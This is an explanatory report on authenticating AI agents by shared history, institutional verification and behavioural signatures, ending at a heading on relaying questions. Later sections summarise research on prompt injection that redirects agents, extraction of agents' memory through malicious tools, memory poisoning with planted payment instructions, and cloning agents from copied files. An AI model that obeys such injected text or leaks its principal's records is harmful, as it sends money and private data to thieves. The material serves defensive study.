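# Authenticating AI agents by shared history, institutional verification and behavioural signatures

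## What does it mean to authenticate an AI agent?

Authentication means checking a claim of identity. A website does it by asking for a password, and a border officer does it by comparing a face with a passport. An AI agent is a language model together with its instructions, memory, tools and permissions, running so that it can take actions such as placing orders or sending messages. Companies let these agents deal with outsiders, including other companies' agents, and those outsiders have to decide whether an agent is the one it claims to be. There is no settled method for this. *VET Your Agent* (2025) calls the question of how to identify an autonomous agent "under-defined". The US standards institute NIST opened a project on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026)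 asks the public, among other things, what would count as strong authentication for an agent.

Suppose a packaging supplier has dealt for six months with a food company's AI purchasing agent, which places orders, queries invoices and follows up on late deliveries. The supplier sometimes owes the food company refunds for damaged stock, and it pays a quarterly rebate on volume. One morning a message arrives in the agent's name, with the right tone and the right order numbers, asking the supplier to send these payments to a new bank account from now on.

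The buyer may have changed banks, or a thief may have read the correspondence and typed the message himself. Other possibilities would hardly arise with a human purchasing clerk. Somebody may have started a second copy of the agent from stolen configuration files, or the message may come from the genuine agent after text hidden in an emailed document redirected it (security researchers call this prompt injection). The supplier is usually called the verifier, the buyer is the agent's principal, and any person or program that falsely claims to be the agent is an impostor. Booth and colleagues limited the initial work of NIST's project to agents inside an enterprise and left cases like this one, which involve external agents from untrusted sources, for later.

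### Four things the claim could refer to

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and technical literature, distinguishes four types of non-human identity. On its account, the claim "This is the buyer's purchasing agent" could be about any of them.

| What the claim refers to | In the supplier's case | Usual evidence | How long it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The language model behind the agent | A hash (a short digital digest) of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Until the developer retrains it |
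| The configured agent | That model with the buyer's instructions, persona and tools | A published description of the agent, or a hash of its instructions | A session or a task |
| The running instance | The particular process that sent this message | A short-lived certificate for that process | As long as the process runs |
| The delegated authority | The buyer's permission to act on its behalf | An access token traceable to the buyer | As long as the grant lasts |

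Verifying one of these does not verify the others. Even certain knowledge of which model wrote the message would tell the supplier very little, because a thief can often rent the same model, and Otsuka and colleagues count two deployments of the same weights as one identity at the model level. Verifying the configuration as well would still leave a gap, since one configuration can run as thousands of instances at once, and one of those might be on the thief's server. A certificate for the running instance solves that problem, but in Otsuka and colleagues' phrase it authenticates the container and not the content. It confirms that the process is a recognised one, whatever instructions that process is now following. A token for delegated authority shows that the buyer granted a permission, but not what is using it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) raises the more basic problem that an ordinary script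 can use an authenticated agent identity, so the supplier cannot even infer that there is a language model at the other end.

Conversely, if the buyer switches to a newer model overnight, the model-level identity changes, but the buyer would reasonably say that it still has the same purchasing agent with the same authority. Whether the supplier should mind depends on what it wants to know. The model and configuration matter a good deal for predicting how the agent will haggle. For a change of bank account, the buyer's authority matters most, followed by which process is claiming to act under it.

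*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject differently, into algorithmic, behavioural, cryptographic and delegation layers. This list mixes the thing identified with the means of identifying it, since behaviour and keys are ways of finding out who an agent is. But it does address a real risk, which is that an operator could register a valid identifier, earn a good reputation with it and then quietly swap in a malicious model.

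It can also be unclear how many agents there are. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and asks whether the result is one agent or eighteen. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into separate, lasting units with stable and coherent goals. The supplier would like both. It needs thin identity to know who is responsible for the money. To know that it is dealing with the same agent it has known for six months, it needs something closer to thick identity, which is much harder to establish.

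### Why the human methods transfer badly

People authenticate themselves by something they know (a password), something they hold (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). All three rely on the person having one body that nobody can copy. Otsuka and colleagues compare human and AI identity by substrate, persistence, verifiability and legal standing. A person has a living body that persists from day to day, stable physical features that a scanner can read, and legal rights and duties. An agent consists of computational parts, most of which its operator can change. Its working context resets often, identical inputs can produce different outputs, and any legal standing it has comes from a principal.

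One way to authenticate an agent is by something it knows. This secret sits in the agent's files or in the text it processes, so anyone who copies the files also has the secret, and a reset may wipe it. Language models can also reveal secrets in conversation. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) criticises the controls that protect agents' secrets today as ones that the agent "can be talked out of".

Checking something the agent holds works no better when that thing is an API key (a string of characters that gives software access to a service), as it usually is. Unlike a phone, an API key can be in many places at once. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that static keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains one can present it, and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software vendor Gravitee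 in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. These are a vendor's figures, but they fit what NIST describes. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping the key in hardware from which nobody can export it, as passkeys do for people. The key would then stay on one machine, though several instances on that machine might still be able to use it.

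An agent's behaviour is the nearest equivalent to something inherent. Otsuka and colleagues reject it outright because the same prompt may lead to materially different actions on successive runs. This seems too quick, since a die also varies from throw to throw, yet enough throws will show whether it is loaded. They also include behavioural anomaly detection in their own list of partial defences. The variation does rule out comparing a single sample, as a fingerprint reader does.

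Cloning is the worse problem, because a faithful copy is the same software and so behaves like the original, and an agent can have any number of copies. Human identical twins present a smaller version of this problem. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity dispute in which a DNA test could not tell identical twins apart and neither man admitted to being the father, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

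Organisations that manage identity have had the same problem. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, planned to extend its human risk framework to agents but concluded that they needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. One risk Kantara names is "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change but others' trust in it does not. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to a signature of its current code and model, and checking both at every critical operation. This is sensible inside one company but awkward for the supplier, because an identity that expires by design cannot show that this is the same agent as over the past six months unless something else links each identity to the previous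 one.

### Authentication, authorisation and trustworthiness

*SoulAuth* (2026), a proposed identity system for people and long-lived AI agents, separates identity (who the subject is), authentication (whether the present evidence proves it) and authority (what the subject may do in a given context). In the supplier's case, the message may come from the real purchasing agent, but the buyer may have allowed that agent to place orders and not to handle bank details. The authentication would then be correct even though the agent had no authority to make the request.

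Existing infrastructure handles the first of these questions much better than the second. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November 2026 webinar in which the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer rated governments' current ability to make checks before they let an agent act. She rated it strong for using a national ID system to authenticate the person who approves an action, partial for establishing on whose behalf the agent acts, and weak for proving that someone may represent a company. The ability to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was "to be built". These ratings are one specialist's judgements about public services, not measurements, but the supplier's problem falls in the two lowest categories.

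Trustworthiness is whether an agent will behave as it should, which is separate from whether the verifier has identified it correctly and whether it has the right permissions. If hidden text has redirected the buyer's agent, the agent can still pass a perfect identity check and relay a thief's account number.

### What a digital signature shows

Most technical schemes for authenticating agents rely on digital signatures. The agent's operator generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, software combines the message with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to test whether the signature matches the message. If even one digit of a bank account number in the message has been changed, the test fails. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a signature that passes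 without the private key.

An eavesdropper could resend an old signed message, because its signature remains valid. To guard against this, protocols have the sender sign a timestamp or a one-off number along with the message. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes a scheme called Web Bot Auth, which applies the idea to web traffic by having a site check the signature on each incoming request against a register of public keys.

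A passed check shows the supplier that someone with the use of the private key signed these exact words. To conclude that the buyer's agent sent them, the supplier also needs to know that the key belongs to the buyer, which credentials and registries are meant to establish, and that only the right agent can use it. The signature check proves neither. The second is especially hard to establish because the key often sits with the host, the computer that runs the agent, rather than with the model. *VET Your Agent* observes that several industry schemes all assume an honest host. A dishonest host could sign words that the agent never produced. Attestation, a technical proof of which software is running, is one attempt to address this.

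If the purchasing agent has signed every message since the first order, and the bank request carries a valid signature from the same key, the supplier has strong evidence that the request didn't come from an outsider who had only read the emails. But the supplier has almost no evidence to rule out someone who has broken into the buyer's machine.

### Error rates and the likelihood ratio

A cryptographic signature check almost never fails by accident, but evidence from memory or behaviour is a matter of degree. A verifier that relies on such evidence will sometimes let an impostor through (false acceptance) and sometimes turn the genuine agent away (false rejection). With a given test, it can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Requiring a closer match keeps out more impostors, but it also excludes more genuine agents whose responses happen to differ from their usual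 ones.

The likelihood ratio puts the two error rates together. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if the agent is genuine than if it is an impostor. Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that suppliers receive 1,000 requests to change a bank account, 800 from genuine agents and 200 from impostors. They apply a check that 90% of genuine agents pass and 5% of impostors pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass is

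90% ÷ 5% = 18.

Before the check, the odds that a request was genuine were 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives 72 to 1 after a pass. This matches the counts, since 720 genuine agents and 10 impostors pass. The check rejects 190 impostors and 80 genuine agents, so about 30% of the requests it rejects are genuine.

Odds of 72 to 1 in favour of a request being genuine leave a chance of about 1.4% that it came from an impostor. On a rebate of €40,000, that is an expected loss of roughly €550, which is more than it costs to telephone the buyer on a known number. The same odds would be more than enough for a request to change a delivery date.

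The 5% is also the less reliable figure, because it applies only to a particular population of impostors, perhaps strangers who guess. If the thieves have studied six months of correspondence and 60% of them pass, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.5 and the odds after a pass are only 6 to 1, even though the check and the genuine agents haven't changed. An error rate therefore means little unless we know which impostors the testers tried.

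### Contextual evidence

Besides a key, a supplier could weigh three kinds of evidence in this way. Shared history is past dealings that both the agent and the verifier have a record of, such as the pallet that arrived wet in March. Institutional verification means an accountable organisation confirms what the agent is, whom it serves and what it may do, roughly as an employer vouches for a member of staff. A behavioural signature, or fingerprint, is a measurable pattern in an agent's outputs or actions that helps distinguish it from other agents.

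Contextual authentication judges a claim of identity by shared history, institutional verification and behavioural signatures, rather than by possession of a secret key alone. The term is descriptive and does not name an established standard. Existing standards for agents are young. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his organisation takes up this kind of work. He also said that the people who responded to NIST disagree about whether agents call for an evolution of current standards or a revolution, with more of them favouring evolution.

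The verifier may also be an AI agent. If the supplier has handed its accounts to one, no human reads the bank request before the agent acts on it. A software verifier can search every past order in seconds. But it also takes the message it is checking as input, so hostile text can manipulate the verifier as well as the sender. And if the supplier's agent loses its memory in a reset, the wet pallet in March can no longer serve as shared history, however well the buyer's agent remembers it.

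## What does an agent's memory of past dealings prove?

The supplier could answer the bank-account message by asking about the pallet that arrived wet in March. A human purchasing clerk who had dealt with the pallet would probably remember it. An AI agent remembers it only if its operator has added memory to the language model, because the model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It holds the text of the current conversation in a temporary cache, and *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) explains that this cache disappears when the conversation ends.

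### How an agent remembers from one session to the next

Cross-session memory is software that records what happened in one session and gives the model the relevant parts in a later one. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides this process into forming, revising and retrieving memories.

MemMachine, an open-source system from the company MemVerge, is a fairly typical example of how this works. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe it in a paper of the same name. The system records each message as an "episode", labelled with its sender, time and session. The latest episodes stay in a short-term memory, and a language model writes a running summary of them. As the short-term memory fills up, older episodes move to a long-term store, where the software splits them into sentences. It then computes an embedding for each sentence, a list of numbers chosen so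 that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. MemMachine also keeps a profile of lasting facts, such as a preferred delivery day, and overwrites these when they change.

When somebody asks about the wet pallet, the software computes an embedding for the question and looks for the stored sentences closest to it. It retrieves the episodes those sentences came from, along with the episode before each one and the two after it. The neighbouring episodes matter because a message like "Fine, take 15% off then" contains the answer but has almost nothing in common with a question about a pallet. The software ranks these groups of messages and pastes the best of them into the text the model reads before it replies.

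MemMachine keeps the original messages, but many other systems don't. Hu and colleagues describe the usual process as extracting whatever might be useful later, then merging duplicates, settling conflicts and discarding entries of little value. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) rates several designs on how much they forget and summarise, and the simplest of them deletes nothing and returns stored items word for word. Summaries save space and money, and they can work well. *AgentMemBench* (2026) cites a system that repeatedly summarises its own summaries and still has "surprisingly high recall" after shrinking the text by more than 96%. But summaries are poorly suited to identity checks because they can omit the details a check relies on. The buyer's agent may need only "Damage claim in March, settled" for its work, but that leaves out the pallet number that the supplier might ask for.

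### Choosing a question

To use this memory as evidence, the supplier asks the agent about an episode that both sides have on record and compares the answer with its own files. It has to be an episode that an outsider couldn't know about. Such episodes are hard to find because the thief may have read the emails, which cover most of what the two companies have done together. If they settled the damage claim by email, a question about the wet pallet is useless as a test. The supplier would do better to ask about a delivery slot that the agent changed in the supplier's ordering portal, or a draft order that it started and abandoned there.

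The wording of the question matters too. "Do you remember the wet pallet in March?" gives away the answer, so it is better to ask "What was wrong with one of the March deliveries, and what did we agree?"

The supplier should also ask about things that never happened. For example, it might ask how the replacement pallets of 12 May turned out when it sent none. An agent with the record should reply that there weren't any. A language model pretending to be the purchasing agent may well say they were fine. But an impostor could get every question of this kind right by denying everything, so the supplier has to mix them with questions about real events.

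False-event questions work only where the supplier's own record is complete. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) restricts them to areas where the record is exhaustive. The supplier's dispatch log lists every pallet the supplier has sent, so a pallet that isn't in the log didn't go out. The supplier has no such record of what the buyer's agent discussed with its own warehouse, so false-event questions about those discussions don't work.

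The genuine agent may also have good reason not to answer. It doesn't know whether the person asking is really the supplier, and a thief could collect answers by pretending to run a check. He and Yu therefore accept four kinds of response, depending on the question: giving the information, rejecting a false premise, saying it doesn't know, and declining to disclose. A verifier that counts every refusal as a failure will reject genuine agents that are protecting their principal's information.

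### The Situated Identity Test

He and Yu want to know whether an agent's answers come from one particular recorded history, or whether the model is making up a life to fit a character description. Their example agent, Mara, is a 30-year-old software engineer from Montana, and they write two histories for her. In the first, she spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and never went to Asia. In the second, she worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. The public profile (age, home region, occupation, education, interests and personality) is the same in both, and He and Yu call such histories a profile-collision pair.

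Someone might then ask Mara where she found the best matcha near the Kamo River when she lived in Japan. A model that has only the profile can easily describe a charming tea shop, because its training data includes plenty about Kyoto. That answer is false for the first Mara, however well it suits her character. To pass the test, an agent therefore needs what He and Yu call "appropriate knowledge and appropriate ignorance". It has to know what its history contains and must not claim experiences that its history lacks.

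The full test has eight kinds of question. In the table they are adapted to the supplier's case, with invented examples.

| What the question tests | What the supplier might ask | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded event | What did we agree about the March damage? | Leaves out the terms or invents them |
| An event that never happened | How were the replacement pallets? | "Fine, thank you" |
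| Where knowledge came from | Did we ever send you a fire rating for our cardboard? | "Yes", with a typical figure from the model's training |
| What the agent knew at the time | When you ordered on 2 March, what price did you expect for April? | Quotes a price that the supplier announced later |
| Who may hear what | What did our competitor quote you? | Tells the supplier |
| A changed view | Which box size did you prefer before you switched? | Gives the present preference |
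| Resistance to pressure | You did promise us a longer contract, as we keep telling you. | Gives in and "remembers" the promise |
| Memory across sessions | What nickname did we give the Friday delivery? | Has lost it |

### Why the public profile is not enough

He and Yu prove a limit on how well anyone can answer from the profile alone. Suppose that *m* different histories share one profile, and that no answer to the verifier's question is valid for two of them. If someone answers after seeing only the profile and the question, their validity, averaged over the *m* histories, is at most 1/*m*.

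The proof is short. The answerer receives exactly the same information whichever history is the real one, so the probability of giving any particular answer is also the same. Call *p*₁ the probability that the answer is valid for the first history, *p*₂ the probability that it is valid for the second, and so on. No answer counts twice, so these probabilities describe events that exclude one another, and

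*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ ≤ 1.

Dividing both sides by *m* gives the average, which is at most 1/*m*.

A model that always describes a tea shop is right for one of the two Maras and wrong for the other, so it averages 50%. A model that always denies having been to Japan gets the same average, and so does one that tosses a coin. A model that avoids the question does worse. A more intelligent model does no better, because the proof depends only on what information the model has.

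The limit no longer holds if the impostor has any clue to the real history, even a file name, or if "I don't recall" is an acceptable answer to a question under both histories. The limit is also an average over all the histories, weighted equally, but a real impostor faces only one. If nearly all of the supplier's customers take deliveries in the morning, an impostor who says "morning" will usually be right. The supplier should therefore ask about unusual details of past dealings.

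### What the pilot found

He and Yu tried a small version of the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They varied what each model could see, from nothing to a hand-picked set of the relevant records, and counted how often its answers were valid for the correct history but not the other one.

Both models scored 0.0% when given only the profile and 91.7% when given the full history. Across all the set-ups that supplied recorded history, scores ranged from 87.5% to 100%. Among these, both models scored lowest in a set-up that added notes on which records the agent could use and disclose.

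The 0.0% understates how often an impostor could be accepted. The theorem allows up to 50% here, and the models fell short of that because they hardly ever guessed. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers never fitted either history, and Claude Opus 5's fitted neither 91.7% of the time. An impostor who wants to get paid will guess, and will do better than a cautious model that has no reason to.

The pilot also used only two pairs of synthetic histories and 22 questions, ten of which counted towards these scores. He and Yu say that it tests whether their instrument works and cannot confirm their hypotheses. The scoring is provisional too. A program marks the answers by matching text patterns, and 69 of 384 verdicts changed when He and Yu corrected its errors. They plan to have people check 1,000 responses but had not yet done so, and the full benchmark of 25 pairs and about 10,000 questions is still to come.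 The pilot does support the modest claim that these two models could usually use a history when they had one.

### Ten questions

Suppose the supplier asks ten questions that each have two equally plausible answers, such as whether the agent moved a certain delivery to the Tuesday or to the Thursday. An impostor who guesses has a probability of ½ of getting each one right. If the questions are independent, the probability of getting all ten right is

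(½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about 0.1%. This is He and Yu's theorem with a larger *m*. Ten independent facts with two possible values each can combine in 1,024 ways, all compatible with the same public profile, and only one complete set of answers is right.

Both assumptions can fail. If the impostor knows the trade well enough to guess each answer with 80% accuracy, the probability of a perfect score rises to 0.8¹⁰, or nearly 11%. If the answers depend on each other (for example, all the deliveries moved to Thursday because the buyer's warehouse closes on Tuesdays), ten questions may provide little more evidence than one.

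None of this arithmetic applies to an impostor who has a copy of the agent's memory, because they can look up a hundred answers as easily as one.

### Would the genuine agent pass?

The genuine agent could fail because its memory software doesn't find the right episode, or because it finds an old version of the facts. Uddin and colleagues measured both problems with Memora, a benchmark that simulates the conversations of ten invented professionals over a week, a month and a quarter. Each person has an average of 155 sessions in the weekly version and 1,991 in the quarterly one. Facts change between sessions, and an answer loses points if it relies on something that is no longer true.

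Uddin and colleagues tested fourteen systems on recalling stored information, and all of them scored lower on the quarterly histories than on the weekly ones. LangMem, one of the best memory systems tested, fell from 71 points out of 100 to 39, and MemoBase fell from 44 to 15. In 18 of the 25 failed answers to recall questions that they examined, the agent had retrieved some of the relevant memories and missed others. Outdated information also became a bigger problem as histories grew. In one case, a user had moved on from non-fiction to contemporary novels, and the agent recommended a historical biography. So if the buyer changed its delivery address in June, the supplier would be unwise to use the address as a test.

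These scores probably make the supplier's case look worse than it is. All the memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and many of the tasks required the agent to assemble details from dozens of sessions, whereas a challenge question usually concerns a single episode. Two older benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, are closer to that. Uddin and colleagues criticise them as too easy because 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's draw on no more than two earlier sessions. Wang and colleagues report that MemMachine scored about 92% on LoCoMo and 93% on a version of LongMemEval.

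Those are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the 93% comes from the best of several configurations. Changing how many memories the software retrieved made a difference of 4.2 percentage points. The buyer's choice of settings therefore affects how often the supplier would wrongly reject the buyer's agent, and the supplier can't see those settings. *AgentMemBench* also reports that accuracy on LongMemEval fell by 30–60% as histories grew longer.

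Agents also confabulate, producing false memories without intending to deceive. In He and Yu's pilot, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed under pressure that it had attended a genetics symposium in Chicago that never took place, even though it had all the relevant records. It failed both questions that directly tested false events when it had the full history, and answered both correctly with no history. Two questions are very little evidence, but it is at least plausible that a model with a rich history more readily accepts a false event. The supplier's false-event questions would then flag the genuine agent as well as the impostor.

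An agent can also have the right information and leave it out. Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, which introduces a benchmark for agents with a persistent identity. They gave each agent an identity file with its name, its "direct parent" (the agent identity it descends from), its mission and the way it addresses its human collaborator. Every conversation started afresh, and the software reloaded the file each time. They ran each of sixteen invented identities on three versions of GPT-5.6, for a total of 48 combinations.

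When Zhao and Zhao asked directly for the parent's name, all 48 answers included it. When they asked for a four-sentence self-portrait covering who the agent was and where it came from, only 1 of 48 did. In a follow-up with eight identities, the open request never produced the agent's name, its parent's name and its collaborator's form of address together. A request that listed these three items, still for four sentences, produced all of them in 7 of 8 cases. Zhao and Zhao designed the follow-up after seeing the first results and took one answer per condition, so the exact numbers may not replicate. The agents also had these facts loaded from the start, so this tested wording, not long-term recall. Still, the difference is very large, and it suggests that the supplier should ask for the specific fact it wants. A genuine agent asked only "Tell me about our work together" could leave out the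 details that would identify it.

The marking can also cause false rejections. Zhao and Zhao had two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, grade the same 768 answers on a five-step scale. They gave the same grade to only 48% of the answers, and the overall score from Claude Opus 5's grades was 12.5 percentage points lower. If a supplier lets its own AI agent judge free-text replies, the number of genuine agents it rejects will therefore depend on which model it uses. Questions with one checkable answer, such as a date or a quantity, avoid most of this problem.

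A memory test can even fail because it looks like an identity check. An earlier version of He and Yu's cross-session questions used verification credentials as the facts to remember, which triggered the models' safety guardrails, so He and Yu replaced the credentials with harmless project nicknames.

### Setting the pass mark

The genuine agent will sometimes make mistakes, so the supplier has to decide how many to allow. Suppose the buyer's agent answers 90% of the questions correctly, a little below the accuracy Wang and colleagues report for MemMachine, and an impostor guesses with 50% accuracy. If all answers are independent, the pass rates are as follows.

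| Pass mark | Genuine agent passes | Guesser passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 35% | 0.1% | about 360 |
| 9 out of 10 | 74% | 1.1% | about 70 |
| 8 out of 10 | 93% | 5.5% | 17 |
| 16 out of 20 | 96% | 0.6% | about 160 |

Requiring a perfect score on ten questions rejects the genuine agent about two times in three. Allowing two mistakes fixes that but admits more than fifty times as many guessers. Asking twenty questions reduces both errors, if the supplier can find twenty independent facts that never appeared in an email. The supplier also needs new facts next time if anyone else may have read the exchange.

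An impostor with a complete copy of the correspondence and order logs would do better than the impostor in any row of the table. The impostor could search the original messages, while the genuine agent may be working from summaries, so the impostor might get ten out of ten nearly every time, compared with 35% of the time for the agent. The likelihood ratio of a perfect score would then be about 0.35, and passing would count slightly against the agent. The large numbers in the last column hold only if nobody else has the record.

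### What a correct answer establishes

If the questions are good, correct answers show that whoever is replying has access to the record of past dealings. They make it very unlikely that the replier is a stranger who merely sounds convincing. This check also still works after changes that would disrupt other checks. For example, if the buyer moves its agent to a newer model and carries the memory over, the agent can still describe the abandoned draft order.

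For the same reason, recall can't show that this is the same agent as before. The memory sits outside the model, and any model that can read it can answer from it. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an architecture for long-lived agents and treats this as an advantage, because it would let operators pass on what an agent has learned from experience to new instances. A buyer that did this with its full records could quickly have a dozen new agents able to answer the supplier's questions, even though none of them sent the first order. The supplier couldn't tell from the answers how many agents there were.

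He and Yu acknowledge that several implementations could pass their test for the same history, so a pass does not establish a unique identity. Zhao and Zhao state that their benchmark does not authenticate the agent. *SoulAuth* instead establishes identity through a separate, lasting record, to which an agent's changing credentials, sessions and running programs all attach. Its software so far only partly ties past events to that record.

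A wrong answer is also ambiguous. The buyer may have reset its agent last week, or switched to a memory system that keeps only summaries, and the real purchasing agent would then know nothing about the draft order. The supplier should hold the payment and telephone the buyer, but it shouldn't conclude from the wrong answer alone that the agent is an impostor.

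## How can a shared history be stolen, planted or relayed?

The supplier's memory check depends on four assumptions: that only the two companies have the record of their dealings, that only one agent is using the buyer's copy, that the record is true, and that whoever sends the answers is also the one who remembers them. An attacker can make any one of these false while the others remain true.

### Extracting records one question at a time

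The buyer's agent can be prompted to disclose what it remembers, so an outsider may not need to break into the buyer's computers. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) gave an early demonstration of this with an attack called MEXTRA. The agents in its tests store past requests and retrieve the few most similar ones as examples for each new request. The attacker asks for those examples instead of the usual work, in the agent's usual output format.

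A language model wrote 30 such requests for each of two agents, each running on GPT-4o with 200 stored records. The requests recovered 50 past queries from an agent that handles health records and 26 from one that shops online. Each request could retrieve only three or four records, and many retrieved the same ones. Over 80% of the requests extracted everything the agent had retrieved, so retrieval limited the attack more than refusals by the model did. When the health agent's memory grew to 500 records, the attack still recovered only 59.

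In that test the attacker was one of several users whose records sat in a single store. Commercial systems now usually keep each user's memory separate. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, got round this separation by attacking through a tool, an outside service that the agent calls, such as a weather feed. Agents often include remembered details in these calls. The malicious tool's first reply leaves an instruction in the agent's short-term memory, telling the agent to keep sending back what it retrieves. Later replies contain only topics, which steer retrieval towards records the attacker hasn't seen. Many platforms stop an agent after 5 to 20 tool calls per request, so the tool also leaves a note that restarts the extraction in a later conversation.

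The attack extracted 80.0% of 200 stored records from an agent running on GPT-5-mini when 200 user requests called the tool, and 47.0% when 20 did. The best earlier method extracted 30.0% under the same conditions as the 200-request test. Gao and colleagues also extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of records on two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, using test data in isolated accounts. The models were not recent, and newer ones may resist the attack better.

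To see what this does to the supplier's check, take the ten two-option questions from before, with a pass mark of eight, and suppose that the supplier picks its questions at random from the record. A thief who has 80% of the records knows the answer to 80% of the questions and guesses half of the rest, so he gets each one right with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

This is exactly the accuracy assumed for the genuine agent.

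| Share of the record the thief has | Correct per question | Thief passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.5% | 17 |
| 47% | 73.5% | 48% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 93% | 1 |

At 80%, passing the check gives no evidence of who is answering, and even at 47% it gives very little. The extraction rates come from medical conversations, not purchasing records, but the thief doesn't need anything close to a complete copy.

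Gao and colleagues also tried two defences. Telling the agent not to transmit private data cut extraction from 80.0% to 32.5%, and having another model screen the tool's replies cut it to 54.0%. They recommend that the platform restrict which records each tool may receive, because no wording can override such a restriction. Separating memories by user would not give the supplier this protection, because the user here is the buyer, whose agent may well keep its dealings with all of its suppliers in one store.

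Questions about the past are also a poor way to authenticate people. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau and colleagues, 2015), a study of Google's account-recovery questions, found that an attacker with one guess had a 19.7% chance of naming an English-speaking user's favourite food, while 40% of English-speaking users in the US couldn't recall their own answers when they needed them. NIST's digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025, do not accept answers to such questions for authentication. An abandoned draft order is much harder to guess than a favourite food, but an attacker posing as a weather service can extract 160 memories from an agent and couldn't do the same to a person.

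### Copying the whole memory

A thief with access to the buyer's machine, or to a backup of it, can take the whole shared history at once. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, keeps its long-term memory in ordinary files. A thief can therefore copy the agent's history by copying a folder. A badly secured service can also leak much of the history. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed data that included private messages.

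A thief who copies an agent's files can start a second agent that answers every question about the past as well as the original does. Their histories differ only after the theft. If the thief copied the files on Monday and the genuine agent placed an order on Tuesday, asking about that order will expose the copy, unless the thief still has access to the files.

The supplier can make this more systematic by giving the agent a new random code at the end of each session and asking for it at the start of the next. A thief with a fresh copy would still get in once and receive the next code. When the genuine agent presented the old code, the supplier would learn that two agents were using one identity, but not which was the thief. An agent that the buyer had restored from last week's backup would also present an old code and raise the same suspicion.

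### Planting false records

An attacker can also change the history instead of learning it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example close to the supplier's case. An attacker inserts payment instructions, marked as valid only until 30 June, into a PDF for setting up a new supplier. The agent reads the document in May and saves the instructions as one of the supplier's preferences, without the expiry date. On 13 July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

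The researchers built 310 cases of this general sort and ran them on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. The false record stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the harmful action in 50.3%. When later asked to tidy up its memory, the agent removed the false record and kept all the required genuine ones in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. The experiment starts once the hostile text has reached the agent, so the figures do not measure how often such attacks succeed in practice.

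In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents such as news articles and legal filings to try to plant invented facts about the user in models' memory. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence later actions, so the choice of model matters a great deal. When a separate program managed the memory, the full attack, from document to changed behaviour in a later conversation, succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversational tests.

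Waiting doesn't reliably help. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) had agents process harmless documents after the attack, and in several settings the success rate was still high after five of them. There was no general decline. *MemoryDojo* (2026) has a simple model that helps to explain this. The memory after session *t* is

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ),

where *τ*ₜ is everything that happened in the session and *U* is whatever the software does to update the memory. The agent reads *M*ₜ₋₁ before it starts work. A planted record can therefore affect what the agent does in session *t*, which becomes part of *τ*ₜ and so goes into the new memory too. Deleting the original entry may leave its descendants behind.

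*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences, and poisoned memories shifted their answers to the attacker's target 55% to 67% of the time. Records that came in through tools or other agents did more damage than records from the user, which is a concern for two companies whose agents write to each other all day.

A thief can disrupt the supplier's check by planting a false record in either side's agent. If he gets the buyer's agent to store a record of a delivery that never took place, that agent will fail the supplier's false-event questions, and the supplier will turn it away even though it is genuine. It's worse if the supplier's own agent does the checking and the thief plants the record there. He might send it a document that mentions an invented agreement with the buyer, wait a month, and then "remember" the agreement when asked. His answer will match the supplier's record because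 he wrote both, and a match is good evidence only if the two records came about independently.

How often this would work is unclear, because Chen and colleagues measured harmful actions, not answers to identity questions. The supplier can easily guard against it by taking its questions from the dispatch log or the accounts, which incoming messages can't edit, and never from its agent's general memory.

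### Relaying the questions

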